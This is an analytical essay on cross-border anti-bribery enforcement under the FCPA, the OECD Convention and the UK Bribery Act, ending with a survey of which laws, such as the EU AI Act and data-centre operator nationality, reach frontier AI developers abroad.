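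The second test compared companies from the same country. Suppose two German manufacturers have plants in Nigeria, and one is listed in New York and the other has no American business. If the FCPA matters, the first should cut its investment in Nigeria more. Christensen and colleagues counted a company as exposed to American law if it had an American listing or a significant American operation before 2005. After that year, exposed companies cut their capital spending in highly corrupt countries by about 16 percent relative to unexposed companies. In less corrupt countries, the two groups behaved much alike.

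The 16 percent estimate is probably better as evidence that American law mattered than as a measure of how much investment disappeared. If the second German company took over some of the first one's business, the gap between them would overstate the total loss. Some versions of the estimate are also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

The finding about American companies is also limited to the change after 2005, and they had been subject to the ban since 1977. Some may have already left corrupt countries by then, so they had less business there to cut. The study shows that tougher enforcement did not add to American companies' disadvantage, but they could still have had one from before 2005.

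The new enforcement also delayed companies' acquisitions and added to their administrative work. After 2005, exposed companies that bought businesses in highly corrupt countries took about 34 percent longer to complete the purchase than comparable buyers, or about 43 extra days. The cuts in capital spending were concentrated among companies whose size and structure made good internal controls difficult, so part of the lost investment was probably honest business that cost too much to supervise.

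In 2019 Walmart paid $282 million to settle charges over payments in Brazil, Mexico and India. It had also spent $613 million on investigations and $294 million on a worldwide compliance programme, so the penalty was less than a quarter of the total.

There was also some benefit. Companies with operations in highly corrupt countries became less likely than others to report weak internal controls or to have to correct clerical errors in their accounts.

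### Exports, and how corrupt the customer is

D'Souza (2009), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, studied exports from 1992 to 2006. Countries' new bribery laws took effect at different times, so she could compare each country's exports before and after its law, and its exports to more corrupt countries with those to less corrupt ones.

The treaty had no measurable effect on its members' total exports, but it did change where they went. Exports to a country about as corrupt as Croatia fell by 5.6 percent relative to exports to a country about as corrupt as Italy. Most of D'Souza's data come from before American prosecutors began charging foreign companies in large numbers. Companies therefore seem to have responded to their own countries' new laws when almost nobody was enforcing them, much as American companies seem to have done in the 1980s.

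The relative fall was 13.1 percent for standard goods, such as those that trade on commodity exchanges, but only 3.3 percent for specialised goods. D'Souza suggests that an official who wants a bribe can easily buy standard goods from somebody else. It may also be easier to hide a bribe in the price of a complicated machine.

In 1981, by contrast, American companies expected aircraft makers to be among the worst affected. The treaty may explain the difference, since the main makers of large aircraft were in countries that joined it, while copper and grain come from all over the world. Basarik Kasap, in *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention*, objects to the general conclusion that the treaty harms exports to corrupt markets, and argues that researchers should separate countries that merely ratified the treaty from those that enforced it.

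A ban on paying bribes can help a company. An executive who says that paying would mean prison at home has a convincing reason to refuse, and an official who knows this may not bother to ask. Crippa argues that the benefit depends on what a company loses by refusing. In a moderately corrupt country, it can usually get the permit or contract legally, so it saves the money it would have spent on the bribe. In an extremely corrupt one, the best business goes only to companies that pay, so a company that refuses loses that business.

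He tested this on investment decisions by 3,871 companies between 2006 and 2011. Companies from treaty countries were no more or less likely than others to invest where there was little corruption. In moderately corrupt countries, such as Italy, Mexico and Taiwan, they were up to 27 percent more likely to invest. In extremely corrupt ones, such as Nigeria and Kazakhstan, they were 52 percent less likely.

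If Crippa is right, the modest average fall that Christensen and colleagues found could combine gains in some countries with much larger losses in others. The regulated companies probably differed from the unregulated ones in other ways too, but Crippa got similar results from a second method that used total investment between pairs of countries.

### The UK Bribery Act

Britain replaced its weak law with the Bribery Act 2010, which came into force in July 2011. Under the act, a company commits an offence if somebody working on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The offence applies to companies formed in Britain and to any foreign company that carries on part of its business there, even if the bribe has no connection with Britain. An American company with a London branch can be guilty because its agent bribed an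 official in Angola. The FCPA does not apply to foreign companies merely because they do business in the United States.

Stefan Zeume's 2017 study, as Christensen and colleagues summarise it, found that the act reduced the value of British companies operating in highly corrupt countries. Those companies then opened fewer subsidiaries outside the OECD, bought fewer businesses there and grew more slowly. Competitors with no British connection gained value. Amanda Sanseverino's 2019 study found that American companies with British operations reported lower revenue from highly corrupt countries.

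These losses are larger than the ones that followed the increase in American enforcement, though Britain and many of its competitors belonged to the treaty. This is probably because Britain had suddenly become stricter than most other members. When one member applies a common ban much more strictly than the others, it can put its own companies at a disadvantage, as the United States did in 1977. The act limited the damage by also covering foreign companies with British business, but rivals without British business rose in value, which suggests that investors still expected them to benefit.

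### Bribery by companies outside the treaty

Bribery doesn't necessarily fall overall when German and French companies pay fewer bribes. Jensen and Malesky's *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* examines foreign companies in Vietnam. Once members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention came under pressure to enforce it, bribery fell sharply among their companies and rose about as sharply among companies from other countries. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* reports that the rise was large enough to cancel out the fall.

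*“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a model of competition between the two groups. In an invented example, a Chinese company is considering a bribe of 3 for a contract that would earn it 10, and it loses the 3 even if the official chooses another bidder. If its German rivals also bribe, it has perhaps a one-in-four chance of winning, so the bribe is worth only 2.5 on average and the company doesn't pay. If the Germans stop bribing, its chance rises to one in two, the bribe becomes worth 5, and the company pays. In this example, companies outside the treaty have more to gain from bribery when the treaty works better on its members.

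Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, tested the idea worldwide. They collected more than a thousand alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019, using only cases that somebody outside the briber's home country had discovered. Without this restriction, a country with active prosecutors would look more corrupt than one that never investigates. They then looked at what happened after 2010, when the treaty's members began to face reviews of how well they enforced their laws.

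Bribery by companies from reviewed countries fell by 135 percent of its earlier level relative to bribery by companies from other countries. A fall cannot exceed 100 percent, so some of the difference was probably a rise in bribery by the other companies. The pattern across markets supports this. Where the two groups hardly competed, bribery by companies from reviewed countries almost disappeared, and bribery by the others changed little. Where they competed most, the others added nearly twice as many cases as the companies from reviewed countries gave up.

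The second group includes treaty members that had not yet been through the new review, so the comparison is not strictly between members and outsiders. The data also exclude undiscovered bribes. Even so, the results agree with the Vietnamese study and the model, and are probably the best available evidence on whether the treaty reduced bribery overall.

The investment figures look more encouraging. Christensen and colleagues found no general increase in investment by non-members in highly corrupt countries. Non-members invested more where they were already established, but this replaced less than half of what treaty members withdrew. The two sets of results are compatible, because a company can start bribing for contracts without building anything. The investment data stop in 2012, a year before China launched the Belt and Road programme, under which it has financed large construction projects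 in poor countries.

None of these studies examines Chinese companies separately, but their general finding gives American companies reason to worry about Chinese rivals. The threat of American prosecution does not seem to close the gap. Only two of the 101 foreign defendants up to 2017 came from countries outside the treaty, although more FCPA cases involved bribes in China than in any other country. American prosecutors evidently found it much easier to punish companies for bribing Chinese officials than to punish Chinese companies.

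Prosecuting foreign companies therefore seems to have solved about half of the problem that American business complained about in the 1980s. It put American companies on a more equal footing with European and Japanese ones, but did much less about rivals whose governments had not signed.

### Complaints about American enforcement

Foreign governments had little reason to object while American prosecutors left their companies alone. Garrett (2011) describes how this changed once prosecutors began to advertise that they were targeting foreign corporations. One of the angriest responses was a 2019 report to the French prime minister by a group led by the legislator Raphaël Gauvain. It accused the United States of turning the law into a "weapon of destruction" in an economic war and recommended making it harder for French companies to give information to foreign authorities.

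The complaint has a serious argument behind it. In 2019 *The Economist* asked readers to imagine China fining Amazon $5 billion for conduct in Africa that was legal in America, because somebody had discussed it on the Chinese app WeChat. Americans would find this outrageous, but American prosecutors have relied on links to the United States that are not much stronger.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because French law has banned foreign bribery since 2000, so a French company that American prosecutors charge with it has nearly always broken French law too. But France agreed to the rule, which is different from agreeing that Americans should enforce it on French companies. The treaty's rules on jurisdiction don't mention stock listings, the link that American cases most often rely on.

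A home state can usually keep American agencies from prosecuting its companies by acting against them itself. Brewster finds that American agencies mostly bring cases against foreign companies whose own regulators have failed to act. When British prosecutors took on the engine maker Rolls-Royce, the Americans deferred to them and helped. The *Hoskins* ruling also protects individuals with no ties to the United States (Martin 2018, *Prosecuting foreigners under the FCPA*), but it does little for a company whose shares trade in New York.

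Officials have also defended American cases by saying they encourage other governments to bring their own. Acorn and Allen's *Transnational Legal Spillover* casts doubt on this. Once they took account of how much each country exports to corrupt markets, an American case against one of a country's companies no longer predicted whether that country's own prosecutors would act.

#### Whether prosecutors single out foreign companies

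The French report relied mainly on the number of European companies among the defendants. This proves little, since Europe has many large companies that do business in corrupt countries. A more troubling study by Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis found that foreign companies paid higher penalties than American ones, even after controlling for the size of the bribe and whether the company had reported itself. The study could not control for the strength of the evidence, the involvement of senior executives or how far the company cooperated.

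Luskin and Vuona examined some of these missing factors in criminal cases that ended between April 2016 and January 2025. The dataset has 82 cases, 42 with American parent companies and 40 with foreign ones, according to Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues (2026), in *FCPA Enforcement*. Luskin and Vuona compared the settlements of American and foreign companies with similar misconduct, histories, cooperation and efforts to reform, and found no sign that either nationality fared worse. Foreign companies got harsh terms more often because they were less willing to report themselves and to cooperate.

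This is good evidence that prosecutors do not set higher penalties for foreign companies out of favouritism, but weaker evidence that the system treats everyone equally. A foreign company may find it harder to cooperate, especially if its own government restricts what it can hand over, and a discount for cooperation would then unintentionally favour Americans. Matching companies that prosecutors had already pursued also cannot show how prosecutors chose them. Luskin is a partner in a law firm that works on such cases.

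Crippa (2023), in *Global Firms and Global Sheriffs?*, studied that choice using known allegations of bribery by non-American companies. American authorities could in principle have investigated nearly all of these allegations, but they investigated about 38 percent. The chance of an investigation was about 61 percent for a company with investment in the United States and 33 percent for one without. He thinks this is because a company with American customers and staff has a reputation to protect there, so it cooperates and gives prosecutors the documents they need.

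Which companies prosecutors charge therefore seems to depend more on how easily they can make a case than on whom they would like to hurt. *Cross-National Patterns in FCPA Enforcement* (McLean, 2012) supports this, as it found more cases where there was more American investment and more corruption. So do the 82 cases that Luskin and Vuona studied, 25 of which featured bribes in Brazil, mainly because a huge Brazilian investigation of the state oil company had uncovered them. But a company from a friendly country is still more likely to face charges if it has invested heavily in America than if it has stayed away, and Europeans can reasonably resent that.

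American companies, meanwhile, still complain that the law handicaps them, though this complaint and the previous one cannot both be entirely right. President Trump gave the companies' complaint as his reason for pausing new cases in February 2025.

#### Lost investment in poor countries

A law that makes companies leave corrupt countries also takes investment away from people who may need it. The studies agree that this happens, and Crippa's results suggest that the most corrupt countries lose the most. The companies that replace the departing ones may be those most willing to bribe.

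It is uncertain whether the host country ends up poorer. Some of the lost projects may have gone ahead mainly because of a bribe, such as a power station at twice the honest price. Local companies may also have taken over some of the business. Christensen and colleagues did not measure either effect, and they leave open whether the law helped or harmed economic growth in the host countries. The loss is clearest where a company gave up an honest project because it could not afford the compliance work. Governments could reduce that cost by saying clearly what controls they expect from smaller companies.

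#### Leaving American exchanges

A foreign company could also try to escape the FCPA by giving up its American listing. Christensen and colleagues classified companies by the American ties they had before 2005, so that later departures would not distort the results. They did not count how many companies left or ask why, so their study cannot show how often the law drove companies away.

Delisting would bring only partial relief. The accounting provisions, on which so many cases rely, would no longer apply to the company's future records. But the company would still be liable for earlier conduct, and its American subsidiaries would remain domestic concerns. Many more foreign multinationals have American operations (37 percent of the companies in the study by Christensen and colleagues) than American listings (3 percent). Crippa's findings suggest that a company that delists but keeps its American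 factories and customers would still be an attractive target.

To escape the law almost completely, a company would also have to give up the American market, which would cost most large multinationals far more than complying. A frontier AI developer could avoid a stock listing more easily, because it can raise billions from private investors. A law that relied on stock listings to reach foreign developers would probably miss some of the most important ones.

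## How treaty members are held to enforcing the ban

A government that joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention gains most commercially if the other members prosecute their companies for foreign bribery and it does not prosecute its own. This temptation made governments reluctant to agree to the ban, and it remains after the ban is passed because companies can keep bribing once they realise that nobody is investigating. Not prosecuting also saves the government money, since evidence of foreign bribery is mostly abroad and expensive to collect.

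Economists call enforcing the ban a collective-action problem, because all the members would be better off if everyone enforced it. Other governments can easily confirm that a country has passed a law by reading it, but it's harder for them to check whether the country enforces it, because a country with no cases may have companies that obey the law or prosecutors who don't pursue violations.

### How the reviews work

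The Convention relies on peer review to tell the difference. The Working Group on Bribery, in which each party has representatives, meets four times a year in Paris and examines its members one at a time. Phase 1 of the reviews compared each country's laws with the treaty, and Phase 2 looked at how the country applied them. Phases 3 and 4 have concentrated on enforcement. A review usually goes like this:

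1. The country answers a written questionnaire about its laws, its cases and the resources it gives investigators.
2. Examiners from two other member countries visit with OECD staff. They interview officials and also hear from companies, academics and campaigners.
3. The examiners draft a report with recommendations, and the Working Group debates and adopts it.
4. The OECD publishes the report.
5. The country reports back, usually after two years, and the Working Group judges which recommendations it has carried out.
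6. If the country has done too little, the Working Group can criticise it in a press release or send a mission to press its officials or ministers.

The Working Group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, so the country under review cannot veto the findings. This is unusual and valuable, because a government that could block criticism probably would.

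The Working Group cannot fine a country, order a prosecution or reopen a case that prosecutors have dropped. The strongest pressure it can apply is embarrassment, which works better on some governments than others. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the OECD's governing council suspended Russia from the Working Group's activities but kept it subject to monitoring.

The best evidence that reviews help comes from Crippa, Malesky and Picci, who found that bribery by companies from reviewed countries fell sharply once the reviews began to focus on enforcement. But American prosecutors were also charging many foreign companies in those years, which probably explains some of the drop.

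Reviews seem better at changing laws than at producing cases. After its 2013 review, Belgium gave prosecutors more time to bring bribery cases, expanded corporate liability and protected whistleblowers. Yet Belga News Agency reported that by the next review Belgium had convicted only five individuals and punished no companies. A parliament can satisfy a recommendation by passing a bill, but a conviction requires investigators, foreign evidence and a willing prosecutor. In July 2026 the Working Group praised Latvia's progress but found significant shortcomings in Slovakia, according to Boguslawski (2026), in *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*.

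### Which members enforce the ban

Transparency International grades exporting countries by the investigations they opened, the charges they filed and the cases they finished over four years, relative to their share of world exports. Its *Exporting Corruption 2022* covered 47 exporters, 43 of them parties to the Convention, and rated only Switzerland and the United States, which together had 11.8 percent of global exports, as active enforcers. Two years earlier, four countries with 16.5 percent of exports had that rating, but Britain and Israel had since dropped to "moderate". The 38 lowest-rated countries, which included China and India, accounted for 55 percent of exports. India still had no law against foreign bribery, although the UN convention requires one.

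The grades are somewhat unfair to countries whose companies rarely bribe, because a country with nothing to prosecute looks the same as one that isn't trying. This probably doesn't explain most of the 38.

By the end of 2024 the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings and imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative and civil proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), which uses figures its members report themselves. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024, though more cases against companies were being settled.

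Prosecutors can fail to bring cases for innocent reasons, such as the difficulty of getting foreign evidence or, in some countries, a very high standard for proving bribery at trial. But according to Brewster's *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, governments may also not care about crimes committed abroad, or may pressure prosecutors to spare national companies. Article 5 of the Convention is supposed to prevent such pressure.

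### Britain's BAE inquiry

The most important test of Article 5 came in Britain. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, was investigating whether the arms maker BAE Systems had paid about $2 billion to Saudi officials in connection with Al-Yamamah, a sale of Tornado aircraft and other arms that Margaret Thatcher's government had negotiated. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism. In December 2006 the office's director ended the investigation after Tony Blair's government pressed him to consider the danger to national security.

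BAE was one of Britain's largest exporters and employers, and Saudi Arabia was a close partner, so all three considerations Article 5 forbids (economic interest, foreign relations and the suspect's identity) favoured dropping the case. The government instead cited national security, which Article 5 does not mention.

This is defensible, because the governments that signed a treaty about bribery presumably did not mean to promise to let a prosecution lead to their citizens' deaths. But Britain was in danger only because its relations with Saudi Arabia might suffer, which Article 5 requires prosecutors to ignore. If a threat can turn a diplomatic problem into a security problem, any government that is useful enough to a treaty member can protect officials bribed by that member's companies by making a threat.

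Two campaigning organisations sued, and a lower court found the decision unlawful. In July 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that ruling. The director had said that he would have dropped the case even if doing so breached the Convention, so the judges did not need to decide what Article 5 required. No international court can rule on the question in response to a campaigner's complaint, so the Working Group was the only remaining body that could review the decision. It was openly sceptical of Britain's explanation and doubted that the decision complied with the treaty.

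American authorities then opened their own investigation, and the Serious Fraud Office began a new one into BAE's business in Tanzania. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included making false statements about its FCPA compliance programme, and paid $400 million. In Britain it admitted accounting violations and paid about $50 million. It did not plead guilty to bribery in either country.

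Article 5 did not stop Britain from dropping the Saudi investigation, but the scandal and the Working Group's criticism led to the Bribery Act 2010, which is stricter than the FCPA in several respects.

### Leaving it to the Americans

Britain objected less to the American case than one might expect, and most governments behaved similarly. Brewster calls this "negative comity", a term Stephan had also used. Comity is the respect states show for each other's laws and legal decisions. It is negative here because the other governments contributed mainly by not interfering. In the Convention's first decade, only ten of the other 34 members completed even one enforcement action.

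Some treaty members gave US prosecutors a little help, beyond not interfering. French magistrates passed evidence about the oil company Total to the US Justice Department, which prosecuted it. That let France see its law enforced without having to punish one of its largest companies itself.

The arrangement solved much of the collective-action problem. If American prosecutors will charge a French company anyway, France gains little by ignoring the company's bribes. But it worked only for companies that American law reaches, and only while American prosecutors were willing to bring cases. It may also have discouraged other members from training their own investigators. Brewster cites the political scientist Michael Allen's argument that governments invest too little in enforcement when they can rely on someone else's.

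American prosecutors did not always defer to a company's home country. Norway had already fined its oil company Statoil $3 million for bribing Iranian officials when the Justice Department brought a second case, which cost Statoil another $10.5 million. No rule of international law prevents two states from punishing a company for the same bribe.

### Settlements that governments share

In the largest cases since about 2016, several governments have investigated together, negotiated with the company together, and divided the money. Brewster found that eight of the ten largest cases under the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, including the top five, ended in this kind of shared settlement. The 2008 Siemens case was an early model. German police raided the company first, and Germany and the United States each collected $800 million.

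The money is divided by "crediting", which means that American prosecutors set a penalty and subtract some or all of what the company pays to other governments. In 2022 the Swiss engineering company ABB settled charges that it had paid more than $37 million in bribes to win a $160 million contract from South Africa's state electricity company. The Justice Department set a penalty of $315 million, which ended up as follows:

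| Who collected it | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 157.5 |
| US Justice Department | 72.5 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | 63 |
| Switzerland | 11 |
| Germany | 11 |

Crediting changes the home state's incentives. If the state does nothing, its company still has to pay the penalty, and the state gives up its share. When Airbus settled in 2020, France collected more than Britain and the United States combined, using a type of company settlement it had introduced in 2016. France also had a say in the terms, which matters to governments that resent American dominance.

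The Americans benefit too. They get evidence they could not otherwise obtain, and a company is more willing to report itself if it can settle with everybody at once. KBR settled separately over its bribes in Nigeria, paying the Nigerian authorities $35 million on top of the American penalty.

The OECD's *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026) counts 31 such cases between 2008 and 2026, with sanctions of more than $33.7 billion against at least 74 companies. Since 2019, nearly 86 percent of them have included a country whose officials took the bribes, and these countries have received about $12.6 billion in all. This addresses an old complaint that rich countries kept the fines while the countries harmed by the corruption got nothing.

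Only 12 countries have taken part, however. American prosecutors have also kept most of the control, because they can threaten larger penalties and are usually unwilling to accept another government's settlement in place of their own. They fear that companies would otherwise hurry to settle with the most lenient government. So the newer system still seems to depend on the American threat, since companies agree to pay Brazil or France partly because they would otherwise have to pay the United States.

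### The argument for American restraint

Jay Clayton, then chairman of the SEC, questioned this role in a speech to the Economic Club of New York in September 2019. He used game theory to explain why a country might leave enforcement to others. *SEC's Clayton bemoans international anti-graft enforcement*, in Governance Intelligence, quotes him as saying that the United States was "acting largely alone" and that some other countries were exploiting its "laudable efforts". He said American companies and foreign ones listed in New York had withdrawn from certain countries, where less scrupulous companies could take their place.

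Clayton thought a law with worldwide aims but uneven enforcement could produce "individually unfair and collectively sub-optimal results". He said he kept this in mind when other regulators proposed using securities law to address environmental and social issues. He did not propose to stop enforcing the FCPA.

The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Memo for SEC Chairman Clayton* (2019) accepted that governments face a prisoner's dilemma and discussed how the United States could get other governments to enforce their laws. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Are We Living in the Golden Age of Cooperation or Not* (2019), contrasted Clayton's speech with the common view that cooperation between enforcers was flourishing. Both views had some support in 2019, when shared settlements were growing quickly but most treaty members still brought few cases.

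Clayton's description of the incentives is right, but the United States is in a different position from other governments. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, each government can punish only its own companies, whereas American prosecutors can also punish foreign rivals that have shares listed in New York, and often have. If the United States enforced less, it would therefore ease the burden on many of those competitors as well as on American companies.

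His argument is stronger against companies from countries outside the treaty. Brewster points out that more than 280 Chinese companies are listed on American exchanges, so American law can reach them. But prosecutors have rarely enforced it against them, presumably because they cannot get the evidence.

### The pause of February 2025

On February 10, 2025, President Trump, citing competitiveness, ordered the attorney general to open no new FCPA investigations for 180 days, except in individually approved cases. He also told the attorney general to review existing investigations and write new guidelines. Trump said the statute "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster", according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*.

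The order could not repeal the FCPA. Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) reminded companies the next day that bribery was still illegal. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring a case, which is longer than a presidential term, so a company that began paying bribes in 2025 risked prosecution under the next administration as well as this one.

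Trump's order challenges Article 5 more openly than anything Britain did. It cites the national economic interest, which the article forbids as a reason, while Britain gave a reason the article does not list. His administration could reply that Article 5 is about individual cases and leaves governments free to set priorities. That reading is defensible, but it would let a government suspend its whole enforcement programme for a reason that it could not use to drop one case.

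According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Justice Department discontinued about half of its open FCPA investigations after the review. It ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements early, along with a non-prosecution agreement and a corporate monitorship. It also dropped charges against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant shortly before their trial.

The department issued the new guidelines in June 2025, after about four months, and resumed bringing cases under them. They direct prosecutors to focus on serious misconduct and cases that affect American economic and security interests, and to limit the burden on American companies abroad by, for example, finishing investigations faster. The department has also indicated that it will avoid cases with only marginal links to the United States and defer to foreign authorities where appropriate, according to Mondaq's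 *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*. Europeans had been asking for similar changes for years.

Prosecutors must now also consider whether the bribery deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. The guidelines disclaim any targeting by nationality, but this factor is likely to favour American defendants. A French company that bribes its way past an American bidder has an obvious American victim, while there may be none when an American company does the same to a French bidder. The statute originally bound American companies and few of their rivals, whereas this factor favours enforcement against those rivals.

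#### What prosecutors have done since

Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told a conference in December 2025 that enforcement "is not slowing down". The Justice Department was still coordinating settlements with other countries in March 2026, when a medical device company reached a coordinated settlement with American and French authorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026).

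Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes several cases against individuals. A jury convicted Asante Berko, a former investment banker, in August of plotting to bribe Ghanaian officials over a power plant, and he failed to get the verdict overturned. Jald Jensen, who had sold aircraft maintenance in Latin America, pleaded guilty 13 years after prosecutors announced charges against him. Charles Finkel, a former executive at a Swiss printing company's Brazilian subsidiary, admitted his part in an alleged scheme to pay more than $14 million to a tax official.

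These cases show that the FCPA still has force, but they are poor evidence that enforcement has recovered. American authorities started all three before the pause, and bribery cases take years, so the 2026 convictions mostly reflect decisions that prosecutors made under earlier administrations. The number of new investigations would be better evidence, but the department normally keeps investigations secret. Nephew (2026) concluded in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts had weakened American enforcement, and a smaller staff would affect the record of cases only gradually.

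#### The first charge against an official who took bribes

The department has meanwhile begun to use the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2023. The FCPA punishes only those who pay bribes, while the new act makes it a crime for a foreign official to demand or accept one from an issuer or a domestic concern anywhere, or from anyone while the official is in the United States.

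The US Justice Department announced its first charges under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act on November 16, 2026, against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta and three alleged accomplices. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), prosecutors allege that a private company in Tennessee charged clients about $300 each to book appointments at the consulate and drive them there. Part of the fee allegedly went to the consul general, who let the company book appointments that would otherwise have been refused. A federal prosecutor put the total at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

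The alleged bribery took place in Georgia, so the case won't test how far the act reaches abroad. Prosecutors have not publicly charged the company or its staff. The company may have cooperated, or charges may follow. WilmerHale also suggests that the payments might fall under the FCPA's exception for speeding up routine official work. The new act has no such exception, so the official would then be guilty of taking money that the company was allowed to pay. Whatever the reason, a law that targets foreign officials suits an administration that thinks the FCPA is too hard on American companies.

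### How the other members responded

In March 2025, about five weeks after Trump's order, the Serious Fraud Office and the French and Swiss prosecutors who handle foreign bribery set up a joint task force to share strategy and cooperate on cases. They were well placed to do so because Switzerland was one of two countries Transparency International rated as active enforcers, and Britain and France both have laws that reach foreign companies doing business on their territory. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to uphold the rules even without the United States, but also difficulties in doing so.

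Other governments have also acted without American help. In October 2026 Brazil reached a settlement of about 69 million reais (roughly $13 million) with a Swiss maker of banknote-printing technology that had already settled related conduct with Switzerland in 2017. The company intends to seek a partial refund of its Swiss payment, so countries may be able to credit each other's penalties without American involvement.

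This seems less likely to replace American enforcement. The European prosecutors have smaller budgets and weaker threats, and France and Britain have national companies to protect, as the BAE case showed. If American prosecutors defer to foreign authorities more often, a company's home state could shield it by bringing a lenient case of its own. But Acorn and Allen found little sign that American cases had prompted other governments to act, so those governments may not do much less now.

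The Working Group has continued its reviews. Ukraine became a member in December 2025, and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to join the Convention that year, so the American order did not deter new members. The OECD has been cautious in public, and its January 2026 summary of the enforcement data mentions "political pressures on the rule of law" without naming a country. Transparency International more bluntly accused the United States of sending a "dangerous signal" that bribery is acceptable.

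It is too early to measure what the pause did for American companies. Foreign investment figures take years to accumulate, and companies that expect enforcement to return may not have changed their behaviour. Christensen and colleagues found that American companies did not lose more ground than competitors from other treaty members when enforcement became tougher after 2005, so relaxing it for everyone should not win them much back. American companies might gain more if the Justice Department relaxed enforcement only for them and not for their foreign rivals, but other members would then have less reason to restrain their own companies.

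## Which existing laws reach AI developers' conduct abroad

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already lease or build data centres abroad, train and run models in them, employ researchers in foreign offices, and sell access to their models in most countries. OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is based in London but has an American parent company.

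No law governs these activities by binding a country's own companies wherever they act, as the FCPA does for bribery. The safety laws in force mostly depend on where a company sells or uses its models, while the laws that apply to Americans abroad have other purposes.

### Who runs the data centres

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. The projects were in 123 countries and worth about $360 billion. They identified each project's operator, meaning the company that ran the facility or provided cloud services from it.

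| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these included many of the largest. They accounted for about 75 percent of the investment in projects whose operator was known.

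Another research group had estimated that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity was in the United States. Richardson and colleagues added 48 percent of the remainder and concluded that American law could reach about 76 percent of the world's capacity, through either territory or the operator's nationality. This figure is rough because investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, the Chinese data are poor, and the sample ends before much of the recent construction.

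A data centre operator's nationality gives its home state some useful options. Richardson and colleagues suggest, following earlier work on cloud providers, that operators could keep records, verify AI companies' promises about their use of computing power, and enforce regulations. For example, a government could require its cloud companies to report very large training runs by their customers, including foreign customers in foreign data centres. The researchers expect the government would have to negotiate with the host states, and they distinguish a legal claim over a data centre from actual control of it.

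The company that operates a data centre is often not the one developing the model. An American developer can train a model in a data centre that an Emirati company runs, and a French developer can rent one from Amazon. A duty on American operators would cover the French developer's training but not the American developer's, while a duty on American developers would do the reverse.

The 48 percent figure probably also overstates what nationality-based jurisdiction alone can cover. The study assigned companies to countries by headquarters, but American cloud companies often operate abroad through local subsidiaries that are legally foreign. The United States might therefore have to act through the parent company.

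### The EU AI Act and access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the clearest foreign reach of any AI safety law. Under Article 2, it applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the Union's market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". It applies wherever the model was trained, so it covers a model that an American company trains in Abu Dhabi and sells access to in Paris.

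Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

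A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises its main safety measures. Signatories write a framework for managing risk, give independent evaluators access to their models, and do not market a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. The Code calls for risk assessment along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before the model goes on sale. A company that wants European customers may therefore have to change how it develops a model in Abu Dhabi, months before selling it in Europe. This is market-based jurisdiction, like the FCPA's reach over a foreign company that lists its shares in New York.

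Copyright duties under the EU AI Act can extend back to how a model was trained. Kyrychenko and colleagues think that if OpenAI trained a model on a pirate website operated in Ukraine, it could not sell that model in the EU. They rely partly on the Code of Practice as if it were binding, which it is not. But the Act itself requires a copyright policy, and its preamble explains that this duty applies wherever the training took place.

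*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute among researchers over how much the Act changes developers' behaviour elsewhere. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and simply give Europeans more paperwork. Iradukunda argues instead that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and companies would use the European standard everywhere. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for safety testing, because a company that has tested a model for Europe has also tested it for everyone else. It seems weaker for documents that a company can send to one regulator and withhold from others.

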